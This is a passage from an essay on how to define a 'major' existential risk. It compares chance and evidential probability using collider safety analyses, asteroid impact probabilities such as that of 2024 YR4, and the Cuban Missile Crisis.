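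The physicists of 1942 were in much the same position, and calculating first was their drug A. The best option was to go ahead without having Bethe study nitrogen if ignition was impossible, and to give up the test at once if it was certain. Calculating first was second best in either case, yet it was plainly right. Someone who judged precautions by the actual chance of catastrophe would have to call Bethe's work a waste, because the air was never going to ignite.

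This settles how people should decide, but not what "major" should mean. To explain her problem, the doctor has to say that one of the drugs is *lethal*. She means that it would in fact kill him, not that her evidence makes it likely to, because her evidence about B and C is identical. "Lethal" describes the drug, and she uses her credence about which drug is lethal to decide what to prescribe. Garfinkel can use "major risk" in the same way. A physicist in 1942 could have said that the bomb was probably not a major risk, but that the small probability that it was justified a week of Bethe's time.

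The drawback is that "not a major risk" no longer means "not worth worrying about". A funder deciding what to pay for would also need to know how confident people should be that each danger is major. Bostrom's usage avoids that extra step, but it makes it harder for someone who comes out of the cave unharmed to say that the cave was safe all along.

### Strangelets

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Some people feared that it might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that contains "strange" quarks as well as the two kinds found in ordinary nuclei. If such clumps are stable and negatively charged, one could pull in nearby nuclei, convert them and keep growing until it had consumed the Earth. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*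 (2016), the physicist Frank Wilczek said this was "not plausible", and his comment brought a surge of calls from journalists. Wilczek and three colleagues then wrote a safety report.

*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* concluded that well-established physics "firmly excluded" a catastrophe. It also looked for evidence that depended less on theory. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been striking the Moon for 4.5 billion years. If collisions like RHIC's easily made dangerous strangelets, one should have destroyed the Moon by now. From the Moon's survival, the four physicists derived upper limits on the probability of disaster over RHIC's planned ten years and roughly 200 billion gold collisions. The limits ranged from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on how pessimistic their assumptions were.

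A group at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, used stars to estimate the risk instead. Strangelets made by cosmic rays in open space would eventually end up inside new stars and blow them up, so the number of exploding stars that astronomers see limits how often this can happen. The group's main upper limit on the chance of a catastrophe during RHIC's ten years was 2 in 100 million. CERN might have gained from a delay at Brookhaven, which makes the group's favourable verdict a little more convincing. But CERN was also planning its own heavy-ion collisions, so it had a reason to want the public reassured.

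Kent accepted that the theoretical arguments might be good enough, but he did not find these limits reassuring by themselves. He multiplied them by the 6 billion people then alive, so a probability of 2 in 100 million gives 120 expected deaths, and 1 in 100,000 gives 60,000. Brookhaven would never have got permission for an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people, and he argued that a small risk of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certain loss of the expected number. This multiplication is ordinary risk analysis, although the leader of the CERN group, Alvaro de Rujula, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd". Kent also compared the limits with British rules on radioactive waste, which tolerate a one-in-a-million risk per year of an accident that kills about five people. To be consistent with those rules, the risk of killing everybody would have to be below about 1 in 10<sup>15</sup>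 per year, or below about 1 in 10<sup>22</sup> if future people count too.

Kent also caught some plain mistakes. The CERN group had written that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, but their own upper limit on the risk, 2 in a billion per year, would allow one expected destruction of the Earth over that time. The first version of the Brookhaven review described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent complained, the reviewers withdrew the remark and said they would not judge what limit was acceptable.

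The 120 deaths are based on an upper limit, and the true probability could be anywhere below it. Kent stresses this, and adds that if current theory is right, the risk is exactly zero. So 2 in 100 million was neither the chance of disaster nor anyone's credence. The limits based on the Moon's survival were also fairly favorable to RHIC. They assume that strangelets are just common enough for cosmic rays to have made an average of one dangerous strangelet on the Moon so far, in which case the Moon would still have had a 37% probability of surviving. For 95% confidence, the limits would have to be about three times higher.

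In 2005, Max Tegmark and Bostrom found another flaw in the argument from survival. If strangelets or something similar did destroy most planets, only people on the surviving planets would be left to discuss it, so we can't infer from our own survival how common the disaster is. They corrected for this using estimates of when planets formed, and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that RHIC had by then been running for five years on the basis of a flawed safety argument.

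### Black holes at CERN

CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) was designed to reach even higher energies, and in 2008 the public worried that it would make a black hole. Steve Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano responded with several safety arguments, each meant to hold if the one before it failed. The first is that physicists expect tiny black holes to evaporate almost at once. If they don't, the second is that cosmic rays should already be making black holes in the Earth. These would move so fast that neutral ones would fly straight through, but charged ones would slow down and stop. The Earth's survival is therefore reassuring unless black holes quickly lose their charge, and a black hole that could do that should also be able to evaporate. If this is wrong too, either the black hole would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet has left, or black holes made by cosmic rays would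 already have destroyed the dense, burnt-out stars that astronomers can still see.

Giddings and Mangano published no probability, only the conclusion that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke in a talk at Oxford of probabilities below 1 in 10<sup>40</sup>. That figure is hard to take at face value. If every person alive today wrote a safety analysis every second for as long as the universe has existed, they would produce fewer than 10<sup>28</sup>, and some would contain mistakes.

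### When the safety analysis is wrong

Ord and colleagues turned this into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the safety analysis is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

where P(X|A) is the probability of catastrophe if the analysis is sound, and P(X|not A) is its probability if the analysis is flawed. A safety report can give only P(X|A).

Suppose a report puts the probability of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks the report has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The possibility that the report is sound contributes 0.999 × 0.000000001, or just under one in a billion. The possibility that it is flawed contributes 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is about 1.001 in a million, roughly a thousand times the report's figure. If the report had put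 the probability at 1 in 10<sup>40</sup>, the total would be 1.000 in a million, about a tenth of one per cent lower.

Kent had made the same point without the formula in an earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*. He called even a one-in-a-million probability of error "alarmingly high" for anyone trying to rule out a global catastrophe.

A probability of 1 in 1,000 is not a pessimistic guess for the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite a study which estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals' papers were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Physics may be more reliable, but the CERN group's argument about strangelets had around 30 steps. Even if each step had only a 1-in-10,000 probability of error, the probability of at least one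 error would be about 0.3%.

The most striking example is Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. Its designers at Los Alamos expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, about two to four times as much. Their model left out the reactions of one form of lithium, lithium-7, which supplied much of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. The designers were expert physicists who knew the stakes were high, and they worked at the laboratory that had produced the report on igniting the atmosphere. The smallest safety margin in that report was a factor of 1.6, which is less than the Bravo error. The comparison is a little unfair, because that margin applied only at temperatures no bomb could reach, and the report's assumptions exaggerated the danger at every step. But exaggerating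 the reactions included in a calculation doesn't protect against an error like Bravo's, where an important reaction was left out.

In his blog post *Don't Worry*, Anders Sandberg describes a 1940 *Scientific American* article that reassured readers that uranium couldn't explode, because the chain reaction had died out in a French experiment. The experiment was sound, but engineers later changed the conditions. Price (2023) recalls in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that NASA's managers aimed for a 1-in-100,000 risk of losing a space shuttle per launch, while the engineers Richard Feynman asked estimated about 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, so the engineers were about right. Checking their estimate took decades of launches, and nobody can check an estimate of the chance that the world will end that way.

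The evidence is much weaker for the other one in a thousand, the probability of catastrophe if the analysis is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that they have "very little idea" what it should be, though they think it would be bold to set it below 0.15% for the LHC without a serious argument. Most flaws are harmless. Tegmark and Bostrom found a real and important flaw in the RHIC analysis, and fixing it lowered the limit on the risk.

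If a safety analysis turns out to be worthless, a reasonable person goes back to what they would have believed without it. For strangelets, that belief depends on whether stable strange matter exists, whether it can be negatively charged and whether a collider could make it. If each of these has a 10% probability, given that the ones before it hold, the probability of all three is one in a thousand, as in the illustration. If each has a 1% probability, the probability of all three is one in a million, and the total risk falls from about one in a million to about two in a billion. The estimate of total risk can therefore change 500-fold depending on three guesses that no experiment has tested.

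Ord and colleagues argue that the formula doesn't forbid everything, even though no proof that an act is safe is perfect. For example, nobody has a plausible mechanism by which dropping a pencil would destroy the world, so holding on to it seems just as dangerous. They also apply the formula to their own argument. Even if there is a 90% probability that the argument is wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the remaining 10% raises the total risk to about one in ten million.

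### A chance or a measure of ignorance

The one in a million in the illustration is mostly a measure of ignorance. A collider's safety analysis is already either sound or flawed before anyone switches the machine on, and an error in it doesn't change how gold nuclei behave. If a million planets like ours each built an LHC, we shouldn't expect to lose exactly one, because the same laws of physics hold on all of them. If those laws rule out dangerous black holes, all million planets are safe. If they don't, many planets might be destroyed, or only a few, since a collision that can make something dangerous may do so very rarely. Collider risk is therefore much closer to the sealed box that is either empty or holds a bomb than to a lottery with a million tickets.

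Jackson's doctor is just as ignorant about her drugs and would be foolish to ignore how little she knows. One in a million is still the figure to act on if the guesses behind it are reasonable. With the 6.5 billion people then alive, it came to 6,500 expected deaths. Ord and colleagues concluded that CERN shouldn't go ahead based on its latest safety report alone. They asked for more work on how likely the report was to be flawed and how bad the consequences would be, but CERN went ahead in 2008.

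Colliders don't count as major under the chance definition if current physics is right, or under the evidence definition at any threshold near 10%. But the definitions differ over what the extra work would have achieved. In the illustration, a second argument that fails independently of the first, and no more often, would cut the contribution from flawed analysis from one in a million to one in a billion. Real arguments are rarely so independent, and Kent notes that the limits drawn from the Moon and the stars also rely on some theory. Under the evidence definition, a physicist who supplied the second argument would have made the collider safer without changing it, whereas under the chance definition the danger would be the same and the physicist would have helped people find out how great it was.

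## Asteroids and the surveys that track them

Astronomers can usually track an asteroid until they know whether it will hit the Earth, whereas nobody could check a collider's safety analysis against the outcome before switching the machine on. Astronomers also publish a probability of impact at each stage, so asteroids show how such an estimate changes as evidence comes in.

### Where the probability comes from

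NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) calculates the orbit of every known near-Earth asteroid. Its article *NASA's Next-Generation Asteroid Impact Monitoring System Goes Online* (2021) describes asteroids as "extremely predictable" because they obey known laws of motion. But JPL doesn't know exactly where an asteroid is now, because every measurement of its position in the sky has a small error. Many slightly different orbits therefore fit the same sightings. JPL's software samples thousands of these orbits and works out which of them would hit the Earth. The published probability is the share of possible orbits that end in a collision, weighted by how well each fits the sightings.

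*The Potential Danger to Satellites due to Ejecta* (2025) applied the same method to the Moon. Of about 10,000 simulated copies of one asteroid, 410 struck the Moon, which gives a probability of 4.1%, plus or minus 0.2 percentage points. That margin is about what one would expect from sampling the orbits at random. The probability describes the whole set of copies, since each one either hit the Moon or missed it.

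### The rise and fall of 2024 YR4

The asteroid in that simulation was 2024 YR4, which astronomers discovered from Chile on 27 December 2024. They soon realised that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. The probability had passed 1% by 27 January, according to *2024 YR4* (2026). NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) gives a peak of 3.1% on 18 February, the highest NASA had recorded for an object of that size or larger. The probability fell to 1.5% the next day, then to 0.28%, and to 0.004% by the end of the month.

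Asteroid 2024 YR4 is far too small to threaten humanity. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) puts it at 40 to 90 metres across, large enough to devastate a city at most. It is relevant here only because so many people watched its impact probability change.

The European Space Agency (ESA) explains that an impact probability often rises before it drops to zero. Suppose that 100 orbits fit the sightings equally well, and one of them hits the Earth. New sightings then rule out 68 of the orbits that miss. The probability rises from 1% to about 3.1% (1 in 32), although the asteroid's path has not changed. If the next sightings rule out the one orbit that hits, the probability falls to zero.

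The 3.1% impact probability in February already included the possibility that the figure would keep climbing, so its rise up to then was no reason to expect a further one. As with Garfinkel's "nine in ten", there was about a 97% probability that more observations would reduce the figure to zero.

Astronomers took longer to rule out a collision with the Moon. The probability was 1.7% when NASA dismissed the danger to the Earth, and it rose to about 4.3% after the James Webb Space Telescope observed the asteroid that spring. Astronomers then expected to lose sight of it until 2028, but Webb found it again in February 2026, and ESA announced the result in *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026).

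De Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026), in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, describe where the asteroid will be in 2032 by its distance along a line through the Earth. To hit the Moon, it would have to be between 257,870 and 260,500 km along that line. The orbit calculated in 2025 put it at 269,000 km, with a standard deviation of 23,000 km. A bell curve with that centre and spread has about 4.2% of its area in the impact range, which is close to the published probability. The new observations moved the prediction to 280,610 km and cut the standard deviation to 720 km. The impact range is now about 28 standard deviations away, which rules out a collision with the Moon. De Wit and colleagues expect the asteroid to pass 22,900 km from the Moon's centre and rule out any collision with the Earth in the next 100 years.

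### Asteroids big enough to matter

An asteroid has to be about a kilometre across to do serious damage worldwide. According to Scientific American's *Threatening Asteroids*, one of at least this size hits Earth every half a million years or so, and one of 10 km, like the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, every 100 million years. The average risk per century is therefore about 1 in 5,000 for an asteroid of at least 1 km and 1 in a million for one of 10 km.

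In the 1990s astronomers set out to find at least 90% of the kilometre-size asteroids, and reached that goal around 2010. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874 discovered and an estimated 50 still to find, or about 5% of the total. When astronomers had found just over 700, Scientific American used how quickly new discoveries were tailing off to estimate that they had found about 75%. That implies a total of around 930, close to the 924 in NASA's figures. In *Earth is safe from a devastating asteroid impact for 1,000 years (probably)*, Davide Farnocchia of JPL says that none of the large objects discovered so far has any risk of hitting the Earth in the next 100 years.

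Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, reports Toby Ord's estimates of how much the surveys changed the risk. For asteroids between 1 and 10 km across, the probability of an impact is about 1 in 5,000 in an average century, but 1 in 120,000 for the next century given what astronomers have found. For larger asteroids, the probability falls from 1 in 1.5 million to 1 in 150 million. Newberry adds that if the best models of the asteroid population are right, astronomers have found every asteroid over a kilometre, so the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the models are wrong. NASA, however, has more recently estimated that 50 are still to be found.

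These are probabilities of an impact, and humanity might well survive one. Newberry assumes that an asteroid over 10 km would have at least a 1% chance of causing extinction, and says scientists disagree about this. If the chance were exactly 1%, the 1 in 150 million probability of an impact would mean a 1 in 15 billion risk of extinction from these asteroids. Elsewhere in the same report, Newberry mistakenly treats 1 in 150 million as the risk of extinction.

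Ord's overall figure for extinction by asteroid is much higher, at 1 in 1 million over the next century. Smaller impacts and comets may account for the difference. Newberry says comets, which are much harder to track, plausibly add 1 in 120,000 to the risk of a catastrophic impact. That brings the combined risk from asteroids and comets to 1 in 60,000, so Ord's figure would follow if about 6% of such impacts permanently ended humanity's prospects. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* contrasts Ord's figure with a 2022 estimate by Jean-Marc Salotti, who used the record of impacts on the Moon and got 1 in 300 million for an extinction-level impact. As *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* notes, Ord warns readers not to take his numbers as "completely objective", and says they are meant to show only the right order of magnitude.

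### The risk falls and the orbits stay the same

Suppose there are 1,000 undiscovered asteroids, each big enough to end humanity and with a one-in-a-billion chance of hitting the Earth this century. Together they pose a risk of one in a million. Astronomers then find 900 and establish that they will all miss. The other 100 still contribute one in a billion each, so the total risk is now one in ten million, even though the search didn't change any asteroid's path.

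The survey had a 0.9 in a million chance of finding that one of the 900 was on course to hit the Earth, which would have raised the risk to nearly 1.

Ord's figures follow the same pattern. If astronomers have cleared 95% of the kilometre-size asteroids, the risk should fall from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 100,000, and Ord gives 1 in 120,000. NASA's count gives about 1 in 92,000 if the 50 undiscovered asteroids are as dangerous as the rest. ESA's *40 000 near Earth asteroids discovered* points out that the largest asteroids are the easiest to spot, so the undiscovered ones are probably a little less dangerous.

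This is awkward for the chance definition. Over a single century, gravity fixes the path of a large asteroid almost completely. Smaller effects also play a part. For example, an asteroid gets a tiny push as its sunlit side turns away and gives off heat, which can shift its path noticeably over decades. But that push depends on the asteroid's spin and surface, which are facts about it whether or not anyone has measured them. So the chance that a particular large asteroid hits the Earth this century, if nobody deflects it, is almost certainly very close to 0 or very close to 1. This is also true of the 50 undiscovered ones, so "one in a million" describes what astronomers don't know about the asteroids.

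### How different should the replays be?

Garfinkel's two explanations of objective probability give different answers for asteroids. More complete evidence moves the probability of impact to 0 or 1, as it did for 2024 YR4 and the much larger Apophis. Astronomers once thought Apophis might hit the Earth in 2068, but *Newsletter November 2026* (ESA NEO Coordination Centre, 2026) reports that radar measurements in March 2021 ruled out the last possible impacts.

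Replaying history with slight tweaks gives an intermediate number only if the tweaks are big enough. Suppose we replay the years up to 2032 a billion times, nudging 2024 YR4 slightly at the start of each replay so that its final position follows a bell curve centered on 280,610 km. Using the gap that de Wit and colleagues give for a collision with the Moon, the results would be roughly as follows.

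| Typical shift in the asteroid's position in 2032 | Share of replays in which it hits the Moon |
|---|---|
| 1,000 km | None |
| 5,000 km | 1 in 40,000 |
| 10,000 km | 1 in 100 |
| 23,000 km | 3 in 100 |
| 100,000 km | 1 in 100 |

The asteroid is the same in every row. Small nudges never move it far enough to reach the Moon, and very large ones usually carry it past.

A tossed coin avoids this problem because it turns over so many times that small differences in the toss scatter the results evenly between heads and tails. The share of heads stays near one half whether the force of the throw varies by 5% or 10%. An asteroid's path doesn't scatter this way over a century unless it passes very close to a planet. JPL notes that uncertainty can grow dramatically after a close pass. Over tens of millions of years, many close passes might scatter an asteroid's possible paths so widely that even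 tiny tweaks could produce a stable frequency of impacts. Garfinkel's replays may therefore give a definite chance of impact over geological time but not for this century.

The answer depends on which row of the table we use, and it isn't clear who should choose. If the tweaks match the astronomers' uncertainty in 2025, the answer is about 3%. But then observations from a better telescope would lower the "objective" chance, so it looks like evidential probability under another name. If the tweaks match whatever real randomness there is in nature, the answer is presumably 0. We could also vary the conditions at the formation of the solar system, but most replays would then contain different asteroids, and we would learn the average rate of impacts instead of anything about this asteroid.

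The probability astronomers give for an impact can depend on their assumptions as well as the data. *Systematic ranging and late warning asteroid impacts* (2015) reanalysed the first sightings of 2008 TC3, a small asteroid that broke up over Sudan in October 2008. After four sightings over 43 minutes, the probability of impact was 63%, 4.4% or 2.4%, depending on which orbits one assumed were plausible beforehand. Doubling the assumed measurement error cut the 4.4% to 0.37%. After seven sightings over 99 minutes, these assumptions hardly mattered, and every version gave at least 96%.

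Philosophers call the general difficulty the reference class problem. Every event belongs to many groups of cases, and its frequency depends on which group we count it in. According to Scientific American, asteroids 50 metres across hit the Earth perhaps once a millennium, so the probability of at least one such impact in a century is about 10%. About 3% of all the asteroids that could have produced the sightings astronomers had on 18 February 2025 hit the Earth in 2032, but none of those on exactly the orbit of 2024 YR4 do. Choosing how much to vary the replays means choosing one of these groups.

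Even with a longer historical record, people estimating a risk still have choices to make. Beard and colleagues mention two estimates of the risk of a pandemic from laboratory research on influenza that used the same simple model but differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. They also describe Gordon Woo's proposal to count near misses as well as disasters. If asteroids of a certain size have a 0.4% probability of hitting the Earth each year, there is about a 67% probability that a century will pass without a hit. After such a century, a record of hits alone would suggest there was no danger. Counting asteroids that narrowly missed would give a better estimate, but someone has to decide how close an asteroid must come to count as a near miss.

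### Is 0 or 1 the right answer?

A defender of the chance definition can accept all of this and say that 0 or 1 is the right answer. People build telescopes to find out whether anything is going to hit us, not whether the risk is 1 in 120,000 or 1 in 92,000.

Newberry values the surveys by asking how much we should have been willing to pay to learn their results. They cost about $600 million and had a 1-in-5,000 probability of finding a kilometre-size asteroid on course to hit the Earth. Newberry assumes a 1-in-20 probability that the warning would let people prevent the impact's roughly 1.9 billion deaths. That comes to 19,000 lives saved in expectation, at around $31,600 each. The 1 in 20 is a placeholder, but the calculation would make sense with any other figure. It is enough for the calculation that people in the 1990s could reasonably have had a credence of 1 in 5,000 that the chance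 of an impact was close to 1, whether or not the chance itself was 1 in 5,000.

This view also makes sense of the disagreement between NASA and ESA, which put the peak impact probability for 2024 YR4 at 3.1% and 2.8%. If the asteroid had an intermediate chance of hitting the Earth, at least one agency got that chance wrong. If its chance was 0 all along, the two figures are slightly different summaries of incomplete evidence, and both can be reasonable.

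A drawback of the chance definition is that few if any known asteroids could pose an intermediate risk over the next century. ESA's NEO Coordination Centre's *Newsletter December 2026* (2026) reports 2,221 objects with a non-zero probability of hitting the Earth. Under the chance definition, nearly all of them pose no real risk, and any that do are almost certain to hit. Anyone ranking asteroids as a middling danger, above some risks and below others, would have to rely on how confident people are that one will hit.

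For the asteroids we face, the choice of definition makes little difference to whether the risk counts as major. The evidential probability of an existential catastrophe is around one in a million on Ord's estimate, far below any threshold near 1% or 10%, and the chance is almost certainly close to 0. But suppose 2024 YR4 had been big enough to end humanity, with everything else the same. At a 1% threshold, it would have been a major risk under the evidence definition from late January 2025 until about 20 February, but never under the chance definition. Governments would still have been right to start planning to deflect it. NASA had already deflected an asteroid on a small scale when its DART spacecraft struck Dimorphos and shortened its orbit around a larger asteroid by 33 minutes. A minister who used Garfinkel's definition would have had to tell the public that there was a 3% probability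 that the asteroid was a major risk and a 97% probability that it was no risk at all. That warning is clumsier than "a 3% risk", but it justifies the same spending and would have better prepared people for the telescope observations that all but ruled out an impact a week later.

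## The Cuban Missile Crisis

If a few men had been standing in slightly different places on 27 October 1962, a nuclear war might have started. It therefore seems natural to ask how likely that war actually was, although nobody has equations for it like those for an asteroid's orbit, which a small nudge barely changes over a century.

That October, American spy planes photographed missile sites that the Soviet Union was building in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy announced a naval blockade on 22 October, and six days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* (Morgan, 2023) reports that the early histories came mostly from Kennedy's circle and credited brilliant crisis management. Later historians have described a dangerous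 draw that owed much to luck.

### The submarine B-59

Much of the argument about luck concerns B-59, one of four Soviet submarines that left for Cuba on 1 October, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. American crews, who didn't know about the torpedo, hunted B-59 with ships and aircraft until its batteries ran down and it had to surface.

The National Security Archive (2022), a research group in Washington, published a translation of the only known public account by Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, who was on board. In 1997, he described planes flying 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower with their searchlights on and firing more than 300 shells. He said the captain, Valentin Savitsky, was blinded and couldn't understand what was happening. Savitsky could have instinctively ordered an emergency dive, Arkhipov said, and once they were under water nobody would have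 asked whether the plane had been shooting at them or past them. He didn't say that Savitsky gave the order, and he mentioned nuclear weapons only when referring to a newspaper headline.

Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines, went further in 2012. He said that Savitsky did order a dive and call for the nuclear torpedo, but couldn't get down the narrow stairway because a signals officer and his equipment were in the way. By his account, Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking, and called Savitsky back, and the order never reached the torpedo officer. But Ketov wasn't on B-59, and none of the three crew members who support the story saw what happened on the tower.

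The historian Serhii Plokhy describes two scares aboard the submarine B-59. According to *Nuclear Folly* in The American Scholar, which summarises his book, Arkhipov first talked Savitsky out of firing while the submarine was submerged. After it surfaced, tracer bullets convinced Savitsky again that he was under attack. The signals officer's lamp caught in the hatch, and the delay gave the men time to read an apology flashed from an American destroyer. Plokhy draws on accounts from the submarine's navigator and torpedo officer. According to Peace News, both say that Savitsky ordered the torpedo prepared and then changed his mind.

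In Engelsberg Ideas' *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the historian Sergey Radchenko calls the evidence contradictory oral history and agrees with another historian that the chance of Savitsky starting a nuclear war was "exceedingly small". He also thinks that historians exaggerate the danger partly because it feels responsible to do so. The written record doesn't help much, because a report that the submarine commanders drafted in December 1962 leaves the incident out. The National Security Archive takes this as a sign that they meant to keep it secret, but they would also have left it out if nothing much had happened.

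The two sides may disagree more about how likely Savitsky was to fire the torpedo than about how likely war was. Suppose there was a 20% chance that he would have fired it, and a 10% chance that a nuclear explosion at sea would have led to all-out war. The chance of war through B-59 would then have been 2%. Someone could reasonably say that Savitsky came close to firing and still call the chance of war small.

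That day an American U-2 spy plane was also shot down over Cuba, and another went missing over Siberia when its pilot lost his way, according to a press report reproduced by the National Security Archive. Soviet forces in Cuba also had battlefield nuclear weapons. An unsigned and unsent draft from September would have let their commander, Issa Pliyev, use them against an American landing, and historians have argued over whether he ever had that authority. Radchenko thinks he probably didn't, and says that on 22 October the Kremlin apparently forbade any nuclear use and then felt the need to repeat the order.

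### What Kennedy's odds meant

Kennedy later put the odds of war at "somewhere between one out of three and even". His speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, reported the remark in a 1965 biography of Kennedy as the way the odds had seemed to him during the crisis, which is how people usually describe a credence. Greaves, however, quotes the same words as an example of a *chance* that a good theory of political systems might recognise.

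Kennedy's limited information suggests that he was reporting a credence. He didn't know about the torpedo on the submarine B-59, and finding out should have made him more worried. He also couldn't know that Khrushchev thought nuclear war would be suicidal and was horrified when Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader, hinted at a nuclear strike. Learning that should have made Kennedy less worried. Either discovery should have changed his odds, even though it would have changed nothing about the submarine or Khrushchev.

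Kennedy may still have been trying to estimate the chance of war. By Lewis's Principal Principle, "one out of three" could be both his credence in war and his best guess at its chance. But he was also one of the two people whose decisions mattered most. He had to decide whether to bomb the missile sites, not just estimate how likely he was to do it, as an adviser could.

The figure itself may also be biased, because Sorensen was close to Kennedy and admired him. A president looks better for averting a war that had even odds of happening than one that was never likely.

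Radchenko doubts that any number would be right, because "it is impossible to put a number on something that did not happen". This is too strong as a general rule. A fair die that lands on two had a one in six chance of landing on six, and we can say so because we have seen many dice. The Cuban Missile Crisis is harder to put a number on because it happened only once. But Radchenko says that the world is *probably* less dangerous now than in 1962, so he does think that people can compare such dangers, at least roughly.

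### From nuclear war to existential catastrophe

Even if Kennedy was right about the odds of war, the odds of an existential catastrophe were lower, because humanity could survive a nuclear war and recover. The war would be an existential catastrophe only if humanity never recovered.

A war might prevent recovery mainly through nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail around the world. Lili Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Global food insecurity and famine*, estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people this way, which would still leave more than 2 billion alive. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 over the next century. If the chance of an all-out war in that time is 10%, his estimate implies that about 1 in 100 such wars would end humanity's prospects.

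If an all-out war in 1962 had that same 1 in 100 chance of becoming an existential catastrophe, Kennedy's range implies an existential risk of between 0.3% and 0.5%. To reach a threshold of 1%, the chance would have needed to be 2% to 3%, and to reach 10%, it would have needed to be 20% to 30%. Arsenals were different then and nobody knows how many cities would have burned, so the 1 in 100 is only a rough guide. But it would have to be too low by a factor of at least 20 for the crisis to count as a major existential risk at the 10% threshold.

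Scientists didn't describe nuclear winter until the early 1980s, so Kennedy's advisers could have reasoned well and still put the risk of an existential catastrophe too low. Under the evidence definition, the discovery of nuclear winter made a war more dangerous for people in the 1980s than it had been for people with the evidence of 1962, even if the weapons had stayed the same. The chance definition implies that the people of 1962 were in more danger than they knew.

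### Chances for people and states

Greaves's preferred definition of an existential catastrophe, a large loss of expected value, has a version that uses objective chances. It compares two times, and an existential catastrophe has occurred between them if

value before − value after > α × (value before − value if humanity went extinct at once)

Each "value" is the expected value of humanity's future, and α is a large fraction. She suggests 90% but says 50% would also be reasonable.

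Suppose humanity's future is worth 100 before a war and extinction is worth 0. The war leaves a 40% chance of full recovery and a 60% chance of permanent subsistence, which is worth 5. The future's expected value is now 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 5 = 43. The war therefore cut that value by 57%, which makes it an existential catastrophe if α is 50% but not if α is 90%.

The chances in the formula can't be those of fundamental physics. If the basic laws are deterministic, they allow only one future from any exact arrangement of particles, and that future has a chance of 1. The expected value of humanity's future is then fixed from the start, with any war or extinction already included. It can't fall when a war breaks out, or even when humanity dies out, so no event would count as an existential catastrophe.

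Greaves turns instead to macrotheoretical chances, which belong to theories of larger-scale things. We say that a fair coin has a one-half chance of landing heads, which is useful even if the motion of every atom is determined. She thinks our best theories of human and political behaviour, "such as they are", might include a chance of war in 1962 in the same way. We can toss a coin thousands of times, but no theory of superpower crises has been tested nearly that much, so the case for a definite chance of war is much weaker than the case for a definite chance of heads.

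This approach is attractive partly because chances can change without anyone noticing, as in Greaves's example of the secretly permanent dictatorship. Evidential probabilities also cause problems with known catastrophes. If a permanent dictatorship took over in 2010, the evidence in 2023 already includes the takeover, so adding it again doesn't lower the expected value of the future. Greaves suggests judging such a catastrophe by the evidence from before it happened, but a definition based on chances avoids the problem.

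Defining an existential catastrophe by the loss of expected value has a strange consequence for near misses. Suppose a nuclear war would certainly have ended humanity, and its chance rose from nearly 0 to 60% during the crisis. The expected value of the future would have fallen by about 60%. With the threshold α at 50%, an existential catastrophe would have occurred in October 1962 and been reversed within days, even though no nuclear war took place. Greaves accepts a similar reversal when people unexpectedly overthrow a dictatorship. She would call its fall an "existential eucatastrophe", an event as good as an existential catastrophe is bad. But when a crisis ends peacefully, it is more natural to say that a catastrophe nearly happened.

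### Which description gives the chance?

Greaves's main worry about macrotheoretical chances is that the many theories above the level of fundamental physics, including chemistry, biology, psychology and the social sciences, may give different chances for the same event.

A political scientist might describe the crisis as a confrontation between two nuclear powers over missiles near one of them, and a theory at that level might give a 10% chance of war. A psychologist would add that both leaders had lived through a world war, that Khrushchev had lost a son in it, and that Kennedy had recently read *The Guns of August*, Barbara Tuchman's book about the miscalculations that led to the First World War. With those details, the chance of war might be only 2%. An engineer who knew the width of B-59's hatch and the size of the signal lamp might get a third answer. In a deterministic world, a complete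 physical description gives 0, because the war didn't happen. The 10% and the 2% are made up, but real theories wouldn't necessarily agree any better.

We had the same difficulty when we asked how much to vary an asteroid's path in Garfinkel's replays of history. Each description of the crisis fits many exact arrangements of particles, and a rougher description fits more of them. So when we choose how detailed a description to use, we also choose which replays to count.

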